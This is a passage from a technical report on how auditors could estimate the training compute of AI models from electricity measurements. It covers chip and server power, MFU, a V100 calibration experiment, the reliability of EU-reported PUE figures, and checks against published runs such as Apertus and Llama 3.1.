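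Measuring the whole server avoids choosing a chip power and a ratio separately. The worked example's chip power of 600 W and ratio of 1.74 imply 1,044 W of IT power per chip. The GPT-3 benchmark averaged 959 W per chip, including a share of the network. The Brookhaven Llama run averaged 974 W, or 1,110 W after adding 14% for outside equipment. A liquid-cooled server might draw less, since the one in *Cooling Matters* used 14% less power than its air-cooled counterpart in a stress test. That extends the range down to about 820 W.

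The measured range of 820 to 1,110 W spans a factor of 1.35. The worked example's separate ranges for chip power and the power ratio allowed 700 to 1,330 W, a factor of 1.9. For a BF16 run that is the only workload at its site, using the measured range reduces the overall uncertainty from a factor of 4.1 to about 2.9. This improvement applies only to H100 servers and relies on measurements of a handful of machines, none of which ran a frontier training job.

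### Fixed power and operations per joule

In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) tested how power changes with the amount of arithmetic. They did almost 3,000 single-GPU training runs at the Technical University of Berlin, using six types of GPU. They varied the model, number format, batch size and text length, and recorded MFU and power for each combination.

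Power rose roughly linearly with MFU as long as arithmetic was the bottleneck. A single linear fit for each GPU type predicted power with an average error of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting each number format and batch size separately reduced the error to about 1%. The slope ranged from 1.2 W per percentage point of MFU on AMD's MI210 to 4.5 W on Nvidia's A100, so each GPU type needs its own calibration. On the MI210, GPU utilization could not predict power because it read 100% at every batch size, while average MFU ranged from 1% to 44%.

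The A100 drew substantial power even when its MFU was near zero. With a batch of 128, it averaged 28.1% MFU and 307 W. With a batch of one, where memory was the bottleneck, it averaged 0.4% MFU but still drew 189 W. MFU fell by a factor of 70 and power by a factor of only 1.6, so the chip did about 43 times fewer operations per joule.

The same arithmetic applies to a server. If its power is a fixed part P₀ plus a part that grows with utilization U, then

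FLOP per joule = (H × U) ÷ (P₀ + b × U)

where H is the server's peak rate and b is the extra power at full utilization. At high U the fixed part matters little. At low U it takes up most of the energy, and the efficiency falls almost in proportion to U.

The table assumes an H100 server that draws 7.9 kW at 40% MFU. One case sets the fixed part of that power at 1.86 kW, which Brookhaven measured for an idle server. The other sets it at 4.8 kW, based on the A100, which drew about 60% of its full-batch power while doing almost no arithmetic.

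| MFU | Power, 1.86 kW fixed | Trillion FLOP per joule | Power, 4.8 kW fixed | Trillion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.9 kW | 0.40 | 7.9 kW | 0.40 |
| 20% | 4.9 kW | 0.32 | 6.4 kW | 0.25 |
| 10% | 3.4 kW | 0.23 | 5.6 kW | 0.14 |
| 5% | 2.6 kW | 0.15 | 5.2 kW | 0.08 |
| 1% | 2.0 kW | 0.04 | 4.9 kW | 0.02 |

On these assumptions, efficiency varies by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4 between 30% and 50% MFU, the typical range for large runs. Energy is therefore a fairly good guide to computation when the auditor knows the chips were training efficiently. If the chips might have been running at 5% MFU, the floor drops to between a fifth and two-fifths of the estimate at 40% MFU. The Berlin runs didn't include the H100 or any communication between chips, so the exact figures for a large H100 cluster could differ.

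Idle servers also use electricity. At 1.86 kW each, about four idle H100 servers use as much as one that is training. Based on the Brookhaven data, Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Some industry experts told them the share could be as high as 50% in commercial data centers, where operators may keep servers ready to respond quickly, but a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed the 20% figure. If a cluster is idle a fifth of the time, idling accounts for about 6% of its server energy if each idle server draws 1.86 kW, and 14% if each draws half its rated power.

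### The direction of each error

Assuming that a server draws its rated power overstates energy use when the calculation starts from chip-hours, and understates chip-hours when it starts from energy use. Newkirk and colleagues consider a cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains for 90 days, or 43 million chip-hours. By their formula, the cluster uses 49 GWh of electricity. Using the server's rated power instead gives 68 GWh, which is 39% higher.

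An auditor who starts from a meter reading of 49 GWh and assumes each server draws its rated 10.2 kW would calculate only 31 million chip-hours, which is 28% too low. At 40% MFU, the estimated training compute would be 4.4×10^25 FLOP instead of 6.2×10^25. A ceiling based on rated power could therefore be lower than the compute actually used.

Counting only the chips, at 5.6 kW per server, has the reverse effect. It understates energy calculated from chip-hours and overstates chip-hours calculated from energy. For this cluster, it would give about 56 million chip-hours, which is 30% too many. An upper bound on chip-hours would still hold despite this error, but a lower bound might not.

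An auditor who overlooks idle or stalled chips will also overestimate the computation, because they convert those chips' electricity as if it had powered efficient training. This error can invalidate a floor but not a ceiling, since a ceiling already assumes that every joule was used efficiently. The auditor may not be able to detect the problem from a power reading alone, because the ResNet server drew more than 6 kW while doing less than 1% of the arithmetic it was capable of.

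## Estimating operations from power alone on two V100 chips

The measurements at Brookhaven and Berlin recorded how much power a known training job drew. An auditor has to do the reverse and estimate an unknown number of operations from a power reading. In 2026 a researcher tried this on a workstation with two V100s, an Nvidia data-center GPU two generations older than the H100. The median error was 10% to 15%, depending on the method.

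Estimating operations from power magnifies errors because much of a chip's power doesn't depend on how much arithmetic it does. The A100 fit in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* had an average error of 11%, or 34 W at the 307 W the chip drew with large batches. At 4.5 W per percentage point of MFU, 34 W corresponds to 7.5 points. The actual MFU was 28%, so an 11% error in power becomes a 27% error in operations. The 1% error of the narrower fits would become 2–3%, but using them requires the number format and batch size, which an outside auditor may not know.

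### The test workloads

The researcher wrote a script that trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on randomly generated tokens. Each GPU held a full copy of the model and processed its own batch. After every step, the two GPUs averaged their parameter updates over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs.

The script ran in 91 configurations, with 3 to 32 layers, texts of 128 to 4,096 tokens, and batches of 2 to 32 texts per GPU. The researcher dropped three that kept the GPUs busy less than 80% of the time, reasoning that a frontier developer would want to use its chips as fully as possible, and recorded ten traces of each of the other 88. All the configurations trained for roughly the same length of time, so an estimator had to use the signals to gauge how fast the chips were calculating and could not rely on the length of the run.

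The true counts came from an operation counter in PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. The counter reads the dimensions of the matrices as the program multiplies them. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes m × k × n multiplications and about as many additions, so the counter records 2 × m × k × n FLOP regardless of how the chip does the calculation.

For each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the remaining third. All ten traces of a configuration stayed on the same side of a split, so the estimator was never tested on a configuration used in its calibration.

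### How the estimator works

The estimator subtracts all the energy that did not go into arithmetic, then divides what is left by the energy cost of a trillion operations:

Trillion FLOP = (E − a × M − b × V − P × t) ÷ e

- E is the net energy in joules, meaning the energy both cards used minus what they would have used if idle for the same time. The researcher read each card's power through nvidia-smi twice a second.
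- M is the number of terabytes moved between the GPUs' memory and their arithmetic circuits, and a is the energy per terabyte.
- V is the number of terabytes sent over NVLink, and b is the energy per terabyte.
- P is the fixed overhead power of running any job at all, and t is the job's duration.
- e is the energy per trillion operations.

Calibration sets a, b, P and e to the values that best reproduce the known counts.

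The formula needs an overhead term as well as an idle baseline because a GPU draws more power once a program starts, even if the program does nothing. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth et al., 2026) puts this draw at about 80 W for a V100, whose rated maximum is 300 W. Part of it powers shared circuits such as caches, whether or not the program uses them. This fixed consumption made up about 40% of the energy in most of the programs tested, but about 80% in an older type of neural network that uses GPUs inefficiently. The paper's energy predictions were less reliable for that type of network.

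### Results

| Estimator | Signals | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula above | Power, memory activity, NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula without NVLink | Power, memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula without NVLink or memory | Power | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | Power, memory activity, NVLink traffic | 10.4% |

Removing NVLink traffic did not change the estimates, and removing memory activity as well improved them. The memory signal is crude because it measures only the share of time the memory interface is active. The researcher converted this to terabytes by assuming that the memory always transferred data at its maximum of 900 GB/s, which overestimates the data moved when the interface is active but transferring slowly.

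The power reading also covers the whole board, including memory. If memory traffic rises roughly in step with arithmetic, calibration can include memory's energy use in the energy per trillion operations, and a separate memory term adds mostly noise. The same NVLink traffic can accompany very different numbers of operations, because the amount of data the cards exchange in each step depends on the size of the model, not on how much text they process.

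These signals might be more useful for workloads the experiment left out. Enskat and Wiesner expect that jobs limited by memory, such as generating text one token at a time, will need a memory signal.

The neural network had two hidden layers of 32 units. Its inputs were energy, duration, average power, the two data-transfer figures and several ratios between them. One version estimated the operations directly and another corrected the power-only formula. Both had a median error of 10.4%, but they used the data-transfer figures as well as power, so the best result from power alone is 12.9%.

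Either figure is better than guessing utilization. Epoch AI estimated that training ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, took 8.1×10^21 FLOP, based on roughly 2,500 V100-days and an assumed utilization of 30%. Assuming 50%, the top of Epoch's typical range, would have raised the estimate by 67%, to 1.35×10^22 FLOP.

Half the workloads had errors larger than the median, and with the three-signal formula, many were off by more than 20%. If the neural network's errors were normally distributed, a median of 10.4% would mean that about one workload in twenty was off by more than 30%, the European Commission's tolerance for self-reported figures. A longer run wouldn't necessarily reduce the error, because much of it probably comes from differences between configurations in energy per operation, and a large pretraining run may keep much the same configuration for months.

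### The earlier Jetson test

The same researcher had previously tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from Nvidia that draws at most 25 W. Of 26 configurations, 21 kept its GPU busy enough to include. The researcher calibrated on 14 of them and tested on the other seven, again over 200 random splits. The average bias was −0.4%, meaning that overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled. The mean error was only 4.5%, but 59% of the splits contained at least one workload with an error above 10%.

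The linear formula was much less accurate on the V100s. The true gap is probably wider than 4.5% against 15.1%, because the first figure is a mean and the second is a median, and a few large errors usually pull a mean above the median. The researcher suggests that splitting work between two GPUs creates patterns that a linear formula can't capture. The greater variety of configurations in the V100 test, which had four times as many, may also explain some of the difference.

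### How far the result carries over to a data center

The models were tiny by frontier standards, since each card had to fit a complete copy in 16 GB of memory. They also trained on random tokens, which could affect the energy per operation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews earlier measurements of how the values being multiplied affect power. In one, an A100 multiplying matrices of random values drew 67% more power than when all the values were fixed. In another, varying the values in several ways changed power by almost 40%. The effect on training should be smaller than in these tests, because the model converts each token into a list of learned values before the multiplications. But a model trained on random tokens has almost nothing to learn, so its internal values could still differ from those of a real language model.

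The V100 is also old. Its FP16 peak of 125 TFLOP/s, given in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), is about an eighth of the H100's. An auditor would need to calibrate each new chip separately, but there is some reason to expect similar accuracy on newer chips. Tran and colleagues predicted energy from detailed counts of the instructions a GPU executed, with average errors of 14% on V100s, 11% on A100s and 12% on H100s. The documentation for *EnergAIzer* (2026), a tool that predicts the speed and power of AI workloads, gives errors of 8–12%. Both methods start from a known program, which is easier than estimating operations from power.

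Number format is a more serious limit. All the V100 runs used FP16, the lowest precision available on that chip, while newer chips offer several faster formats. Tests in *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reached about 1,930 TFLOP/s in FP16, 3,850 in FP8 and 7,700 in FP4, which uses four bits per number. If an auditor calibrated in FP16 and the operator trained in FP4 at the same power and fraction of peak speed, the estimate would be about a quarter of the true count.

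The researcher calibrated and tested on the same two cards. Calibrations can transfer badly even between chips of the same model:

- Tran and colleagues took an existing energy model, built on a V100 with a 250 W limit, and applied it to V100s with a 300 W limit. The average error was 32%, twice what the model's developers had reported.
- They also found that water-cooled V100s used 12% less energy than air-cooled ones on the same five programs.
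- Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, ran identical matrix multiplications on hundreds of V100s in one cluster. Speed varied by 9%, and some chips drew about 250 W instead of 300 W.

Baker and colleagues list temperature, cooling and wear among the factors an inspector might have to measure to work out a chip's efficiency. Calibrating on a large sample of the operator's own chips would average out their individual differences.

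Using the same cards for calibration and testing also hides errors in their power sensors. If a sensor reads 5% high in both, the energy per operation also comes out 5% too high, and the two errors cancel, which they would not do on a different card. At 250 W, a 5% error is 12.5 W, or about 7% of the 170 W left after subtracting 80 W of fixed power. Yang and colleagues found that the V100's sensor produces a reading every 20 milliseconds but measures only 10 of them, so it misses half of the chip's activity. Two readings a second therefore covered only 2% of each run, which may have added some scatter to individual traces.

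These results all assume that the operator isn't trying to cheat. Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%, with the worst estimate 41% too low. Kimpson and colleagues conclude from a worst-case analysis that power readings alone constrain computation only weakly.

### Adding the server and the building

The V100 experiment measured power at the chip, so an auditor with only a utility meter would also need the PUE and the ratio of IT power to accelerator power. The table shows how far the true operation count could be from the central estimate if all the errors were in the same direction. It uses the ranges from the 10 GWh worked example (1.4 to 1.9 for the power ratio and 1.08 to 1.4 for PUE) and assumes the estimator would work equally well on H100s.

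| Uncertain inputs | Chip estimate good to 10% | Chip estimate good to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chip estimate only | −10% to +10% | −30% to +30% |
| Chip estimate and power ratio | −18% to +37% | −36% to +62% |
| Chip estimate, power ratio and PUE | −29% to +52% | −45% to +80% |

With a 10% error at the chip, the highest possible count is 2.2 times the lowest. If the three errors are independent, the ratio is more likely to be about 1.6. The 30% column is closer to what an auditor needs for a bound, because it would cover about 19 workloads in 20 if the errors are normally distributed. The ratio in that column is 3.3, a modest improvement on the 4.1 that the auditor would get from the same meter without calibration.

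The table treats operations as proportional to energy. The V100 estimator subtracts fixed power first, so a percentage error in energy causes a somewhat larger percentage error in operations. Tran and colleagues found that an H100 running an empty program also draws about 80 W. If that is subtracted for an H100 averaging 600 W, overestimating the energy by 10% would overestimate the operations by 11.5%. To subtract the fixed power, the auditor would also need the number of chip-hours from another source.

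An auditor could avoid part of this problem by calibrating at the rack's power strips instead of the chips. The energy per operation would then include fans, processors and memory, and a 10% error would grow only to between −23% and +22% once PUE is added. Calibrating at the utility meter would also cover cooling and power losses, but the operator would have to let the auditor run a known workload across the whole cluster and repeat it when the weather or load changed enough to affect the PUE.

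## The European Union's reporting scheme and the reliability of published PUE

An auditor who has a utility meter reading but can't run a calibration workload on the cluster needs a PUE to work out how much electricity reached the IT equipment. Often the only PUE available is one the operator published. Since 2024 the European Union has collected the energy data behind PUE from hundreds of data centers, and the results give some idea of how far an auditor can trust published values.

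### How operators measure PUE

Operators normally calculate PUE over a full year because cooling needs change with the weather. The European standard EN 50600-4-2 allows them to measure IT energy at the backup power system, the distribution units, or the servers. Under the EU scheme, operators measure it at the backup power system, adding up a year's readings from every such system that feeds IT equipment.

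Readings taken at the backup system's output include the energy lost on the way to the servers and the energy used by anything else on the same supply, such as a pump or a control system. If 3% of the energy leaving the backup system never reached the servers, a site with a PUE of 1.24 based on readings at the servers' plugs would report 1.20.

Most of the usual errors make PUE too low, which leads the auditor to overestimate the computation.

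| Source of error | Why it matters | Published PUE is |
|---|---|---|
| Design value instead of readings | Designers assume a full building in which everything works as planned | Usually too low |
| Only part of a building | The total may omit shared chillers or transformers | Usually too low |
| Readings from a cool season or at full load | Overhead is a larger share at other times | Too low for the full year |
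| Offices and lighting left out | The utility meter includes them | Slightly too low |
| Server fans and power supplies counted as IT energy | The definition allows this, although neither does any computing | Lower than the true overhead |
| Fleet average applied to one site | Sites differ in age, climate and load | Too low or too high |
| Readings from a site's first months | Cooling is running but few servers are installed | Too high for later periods |
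| Fuel counted instead of electricity | Generators lose much of the fuel's energy as heat | Too high for an electricity reading |

The effect of load can be large. Some overhead grows with the IT load and some is fixed, so

PUE = 1 + v + F ÷ L

where L is the IT load, F the fixed overhead, and v the variable overhead per unit of IT load. Suppose a site has 0.5 MW of fixed overhead and v is 0.1. With 5 MW of servers running, its PUE is 1.2. At 2 MW it is 1.35, and at 1 MW it is 1.6. A design value of 1.2 would be correct only when the building was full.

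Annual averages cause a similar problem for a run that lasts three months. If a site with a constant IT load has a PUE of 1.4 in summer and 1.1 for the rest of the year, its annual figure is about 1.18. An auditor who used that figure for a summer run would overestimate the IT energy by 19%.

The fuel problem comes from the EU's measurement rules. If a data center has its own cogeneration plant, which produces both power and heat, its operator counts the fuel that goes into the plant. If such a plant supplied all of a site's electricity and converted 40% of its fuel energy into power, a PUE of 1.2 in electrical terms would become 3.0. An auditor who divided an electricity reading by 3.0 would underestimate the IT energy by 60%, and a compute ceiling based on that figure would be far too low.

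### What the EU scheme collects

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to require reporting by data centers. In 2024, the European Commission set out the details in Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which applies to operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. German law sets a lower threshold of 300 kW.

Operators report each site's total energy use and IT energy for the previous calendar year, along with its installed IT power, floor area, water use, reused heat, renewable energy and data traffic. The first reports, covering 2023, were due in September 2024, and later reports are due every May.

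The two energy totals would be more useful to an auditor than the PUE calculated from them, because an auditor who knew a named site's IT energy wouldn't need its PUE. But the public can't see these totals. The European Commission publishes aggregated data on an online dashboard. The directive also requires operators to publish the information themselves, except for trade secrets. Operators say that their energy data are trade secrets, according to Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*.

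Even with full access, an auditor would learn little about a site's accelerators. Operators must report server capacity, but the consultants who reviewed the scheme thought the measure might be too vague and found that it could not capture the performance of GPU-based servers.

### What operators reported

That review is the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY wrote with two research institutes. It covers 770 data centers, or 35% of an estimated 2,199 in the EU. Germany accounts for 335 of them. Six countries supplied no data, and Ireland supplied data for 18 of an estimated 123 sites.

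The 35% figure isn't a compliance rate, because the consultants could not find out how many of the estimated 2,199 sites exceeded the 500 kW threshold. The estimate also relies heavily on a commercial directory in which listing is voluntary. Of the 770 sites that reported, only 608 had a stated capacity above the threshold. The Green Web Foundation, which puts participation at around 36%, knows of no consequences for operators that don't report.

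In the first round, operators could leave out their total and IT energy figures if they gave a reason, but about 96% provided both. Around 1% of the entries had more IT energy than total energy, which is impossible if both figures cover the same equipment and period.

The consultants also checked whether the figures fell within plausible ranges:

- For 94 data centers, the PUE was missing or implausible.
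- 183 failed a test of full-load hours, the time a site would need at full installed power to use its reported energy. Many of the results were below 50 hours or above 8,760, the number of hours in a year.
- Overall, the consultants judged 76.8% of the data centers reliable. They count 151 as potentially unreliable, which is fewer than failed the full-load test alone, so the overall result may be too generous.

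The averages suggest a few very large errors. The average installed IT power is 17.1 MW and the average IT energy is 15.5 GWh, which would mean the equipment ran at about 10% of capacity. The medians, 1.3 MW and 5.4 GWh, imply about 48%. A few operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could explain the difference, and the consultants list misread units as a possible cause of outliers.

None of these checks can catch a plausible but wrong figure, such as a PUE reported as 1.2 when the true value was 1.4. The consultants worked from anonymized entries, so they could not compare a site's report with its electricity bill.

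### Why the average PUE is 1.36

The average PUE in the EU data is 1.36, based on 681 data centers and weighted by their total energy use. Most sites have a higher PUE, with values between 1.6 and 1.9 the most common. The weighted average is lower because larger sites tend to be more efficient and count for more in it.

| Installed IT power | Average PUE |
|---|---|
| 500 kW to 1 MW | 1.64 |
| 1 to 2 MW | 1.55 |
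| 2 to 10 MW | 1.47 |
| Above 10 MW | 1.21 |

The European Commission's consultants attribute the trend mainly to economies of scale, newer buildings and more professional management. The figure for the largest class comes from only about 50 sites.

The weighting method also raises the average, because a site's overhead adds to its weight. If two sites each use 10 GWh, one with a PUE of 1.1 and the other 1.6, their weighted average is 1.35. But together they use 20 GWh to deliver 15.3 GWh of IT energy, a ratio of 1.30. In the EU data, dividing average total energy by average IT energy gives 1.28 instead of 1.36, although the two calculations cover slightly different sets of sites. An auditor converting the combined electricity use of several sites should use the ratio of the totals.

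### The second round and the planned labels

Operators filed their second reports in 2025, covering 2024. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) finds that the quality problems have continued and that confidentiality concerns compromised the round. Uptime, which advises and surveys data-center operators, considers the Netherlands the most open member state, but the Dutch data also showed persistent errors.

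Outsiders may soon get some information about individual sites from public energy labels. The European Commission (2026) has drafted a label that puts each data center into one of seven PUE classes, from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9). According to the law firm Linklaters, the EU database would generate the labels automatically under a revised draft, with the first due by August 15, 2027.

If the final version keeps these classes, a label from A to F would leave an uncertainty in PUE of 8% to 15%. That would be good enough for most purposes here, provided the operator's two energy figures were correct. But the label would still describe PUE over a whole year.

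### Why colocation owners can't see the servers

In a colocation data center, the owner provides space, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centers in the EU data. Their owners can measure the electricity they deliver, so they can usually calculate a PUE. But tenants may control the data their servers produce, and contracts often prevent the owner from sharing it without the tenants' consent. Some owners lack consolidated data for the whole building because each tenant monitors different things.

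An owner may therefore know how much electricity a hall used but not how many accelerators it contained. The EU rules let colocation operators estimate server capacity in the first two reporting rounds for this reason. The tenant knows what the servers are but may never see the building's total electricity use. An auditor would need records from both, and would still have to separate the tenant's electricity use from that of other tenants.

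Colocation sites reported an average PUE of 1.43, compared with 1.31 for companies running their own data centers. The EU's consultants suggest that owners often keep spare capacity for contractual reasons and design the central cooling for their most demanding customer. The building's PUE may therefore be wrong for a particular tenant. If a tenant's liquid-cooled servers needed only 15% overhead, an auditor who applied the average of 1.43 would underestimate their IT energy by 20%.

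### Industry averages and company figures

The best-known industry average PUE, from Uptime's 2026 global survey, is 1.52, which is higher than the EU's (Uptime Institute, *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers*, 2026). This average counts every site equally, including many older ones. When Uptime weights sites in proportion to their size, the average drops to 1.36. It matches the EU figure partly by chance, since the two averages cover different regions and use different weights. New, large sites with modern cooling routinely report 1.3 or less.

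Some large operators publish PUEs near 1.1. Epoch AI's value of 1.08, for example, comes from Google's disclosures. Such a low figure is believable for an efficient new site, and the EU data include a few very large or very new data centers at around 1.1. But operators like Google usually publish an average for many sites, and an older building in a hot climate could be well above that average.

A training run large enough to interest a regulator is more likely to take place at a large, new site than an average one. If an auditor used the survey average of 1.52 for such a site and its true PUE were 1.1, the auditor would underestimate the IT energy by 28%, and any ceiling based on that estimate would be too low by the same percentage.

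### The US survey

The United States has no equivalent national data yet. In March 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) launched voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site.

In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, the EIA (2026) listed the topics as annual electricity use, on-site generation, PUE, server metrics, cooling systems, and characteristics such as age and floor area. Each respondent would get only some of the questions. The agency planned to finish a second set of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, and then run a mandatory national survey.

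On November 27, the EIA proposed an annual form, EIA-872, for data centers designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and it expects about 1,400 responses a year. The proposal doesn't list the questions or state whether companies must answer, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Public comments close on January 26, 2027, and the agency plans to run the survey later that year to collect 2026 data. It would publish only aggregated results, so an outside auditor could learn more about typical PUEs but not about a specific site.

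Congress also passed an act on December 1 requiring the agency to add computing sites to its Form 861, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities fill in Form 861, so these figures could come from revenue meters rather than data-center operators.

### How much a wrong PUE changes the estimate

If an operator publishes a PUE of 1.1 and the true value is 1.5, the auditor overestimates the training compute by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or 1.36. In the 10 GWh example, even a PUE error this large matters only about as much as chip power, and less than the run's share of the electricity, the number format or MFU.

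It could still decide which side of a legal threshold a run falls on. The table recalculates the 10 GWh example with different PUEs.

| PUE | Basis | Training compute, in 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No overhead | 1.4 |
| 1.08 | Epoch AI, from Google's disclosures | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | Original example | 1.1 |
| 1.36 | EU average, weighted by energy | 1.0 |
| 1.47 | EU average for 2 to 10 MW | 0.93 |
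| 1.52 | Uptime average, each site counted equally | 0.90 |

The example site has an average load of 4.6 MW, which probably puts it in the 2 to 10 MW class. With that class's average PUE, the central estimate drops below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

To set a ceiling, the auditor can avoid the problem by assuming a PUE of 1.0. The IT equipment can't use more energy than the whole site, so this assumption is safe as long as the reading includes any power generated on site. It also raises the ceiling only slightly. For the BF16 run that didn't share its site, the top of the range rises from 2.4×10^25 FLOP with a PUE of 1.08 to 2.5×10^25 with 1.0.

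No PUE is equally safe for calculating a floor, because there is no limit to how much electricity a building can waste. The earlier range assumed a PUE of at most 1.4, which is below the EU average for sites of this size. Most data centers in the EU data fall between 1.1 and 2.0. Using 2.0 would lower the floor from 5.7×10^24 to 4.0×10^24 FLOP. To justify a higher floor, the auditor would need either evidence of the site's actual PUE during the run or a meter on the IT supply.

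## Apertus and other training runs with published energy and compute

The worked example took its PUE, power ratio, chip power and MFU from different sites and studies. An auditor can check these values together using a training run with published figures for both energy and operations. The auditor estimates the operations from the energy alone, then compares the estimate with the developer's count.

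Apertus is a family of open language models that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released in September 2025, along with the training code. They trained the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, the CSCS supercomputer.

### Two energy figures for one run

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, put the training compute at 6.74×10^24 FLOP. They wrote a short program to calculate this by adding up the operations in each layer of the network, rather than deriving it from chip-hours. The result is 7% higher than the 6 × P × D formula gives, mostly because the formula ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text.

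The developers' energy estimate of 5 GWh is higher than their reported GPU-hours imply. Alps uses GH200 modules, each with an H100-class GPU and a processor, and the developers assumed that each module drew 560 W. They state that the main run took around 6 million GPU-hours, which at 560 W comes to only 3.4 GWh. The 5 GWh figure matches 4,096 GPUs running for 90 days at that power.

| Basis | GPU-hours | Energy at 560 W | FLOP per joule | Average speed per GPU | MFU |
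|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 6.0 million | 3.4 GWh | 5.6×10^11 | 312 TFLOP/s | 32% |
| 4,096 GPUs for 90 days | 8.8 million | 5.0 GWh | 3.7×10^11 | 212 TFLOP/s | 21% |

The 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime, early performance problems and the time spent loading the model's weights. They are close to the minimum possible. The team measured 723 tokens per second per GPU with 4,096 GPUs, and at that speed 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours.

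The 90-day figure is the developers' estimate of how long training would realistically take, including overheads, on a production system that already worked. The 5 GWh figure is therefore for a hypothetical repeat of the run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the actual run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs and lasted roughly three months.

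The 560 W figure is also uncertain. CSCS capped each module at 660 W, and Coles and colleagues note that power, not heat, typically limits these modules during language-model training. This suggests that the modules ran close to the cap while computing. At 660 W, the two energy figures would be 4.0 and 5.8 GWh.

The engineers also turned on vBoost, an Nvidia setting that shifts power from a GPU's memory to its cores. This sped up training within the same power limit, so an auditor could not have detected the increase in operations per joule from the meter.

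### Estimating the operations blind

Suppose an auditor knows only the 5 GWh figure and that the run used BF16 on H100-class chips. The table uses the low and high values from the worked example for MFU (30% to 50%) and power per accelerator (500 to 700 W). The first row also uses the ranges for PUE (1.08 to 1.4) and the power ratio (1.4 to 1.9).

| Energy, and what the auditor takes it to cover | Low, in 10^24 FLOP | High, in 10^24 FLOP | Spread | Includes 6.74? |
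|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GWh, whole site | 2.9 | 11.8 | 4.1× | Yes |
| 5 GWh, accelerators only | 7.6 | 17.8 | 2.3× | No |
| 3.4 GWh, accelerators only | 5.1 | 12.0 | 2.3× | Yes |
| 5 GWh, accelerators only, MFU as low as 20% | 5.1 | 17.8 | 3.5× | Yes |

The first row's central estimate of 5.7×10^24 FLOP is only 16% below the disclosed figure because two errors happen to offset each other. The auditor subtracted cooling and server overheads from the 5 GWh, which covers only the modules, and assumed an MFU of 40%, when the actual MFU was far lower.

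In the second row, the auditor uses the correct boundary, but the lower bound is 13% too high. The 5 GWh includes 2.8 million GPU-hours of overhead, which lowers the average MFU to 21%. Reducing the minimum MFU to 20% corrects the lower bound but makes the range 50% wider.

Apertus's disclosed compute is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the high estimate is above it in all four rows. The auditor therefore could not have shown from the energy figure that Apertus was below the threshold.

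The successor model, trained on the same machine, provides a second test. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens, this time including images and audio. The three main phases took 1.5 million GPU-hours, or 0.84 GWh at 560 W per GPU. Multiplying the tokens by the operations per token implied by the logged speeds gives about 9.2×10^23 FLOP, or 3.0×10^11 FLOP per joule. That is little more than half the efficiency of the original run over its 6 million GPU-hours.

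The GPUs averaged only 17% MFU over those phases, although the longest uninterrupted stretch of each phase ran at 20% to 33%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to job startup, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures. One phase ran in 65 separate segments. An auditor assuming 30% MFU and 700 W would have set a floor of 1.3×10^24 FLOP for this run, 40% above the actual figure. The real error is probably smaller, because stalled modules draw less than 560 W, so the true energy use would have been lower.

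### Six other runs on one energy boundary

Developers have published energy figures, or enough information to calculate them, for several other large models. The figures refer to electricity use at different points between the chip and the utility connection, so they need to be converted to a common basis before they are compared. The last column of the table below gives them as IT energy.

- Figures for the chips alone are multiplied by 1.74, the factor in the worked example.
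- Figures that already cover whole servers stay as they are, once any PUE has been divided out.
- The GH200 figure includes the general-purpose processor, so it goes up by only 14%, Epoch AI's allowance for equipment outside the server.

| Run | Chip and format | Energy | What it covers | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of peak speed | 10^11 FLOP per joule, as published | 10^11 FLOP per joule of IT energy |
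|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100, FP16 | 1.29 GWh | Servers and building | 3.1×10^23 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LaMDA | TPU v3, BF16 | 0.45 GWh | Servers and building | 3.6×10^23 | 57% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| PaLM | TPU v4, BF16 | 3.2 GWh | Servers | 2.5×10^24 | 30% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| BLOOM | A100, BF16 | 0.43 GWh | Chips | 3.9×10^23 | 32% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100, BF16 | 21.6 GWh | Chips | 3.8×10^25 | 35% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
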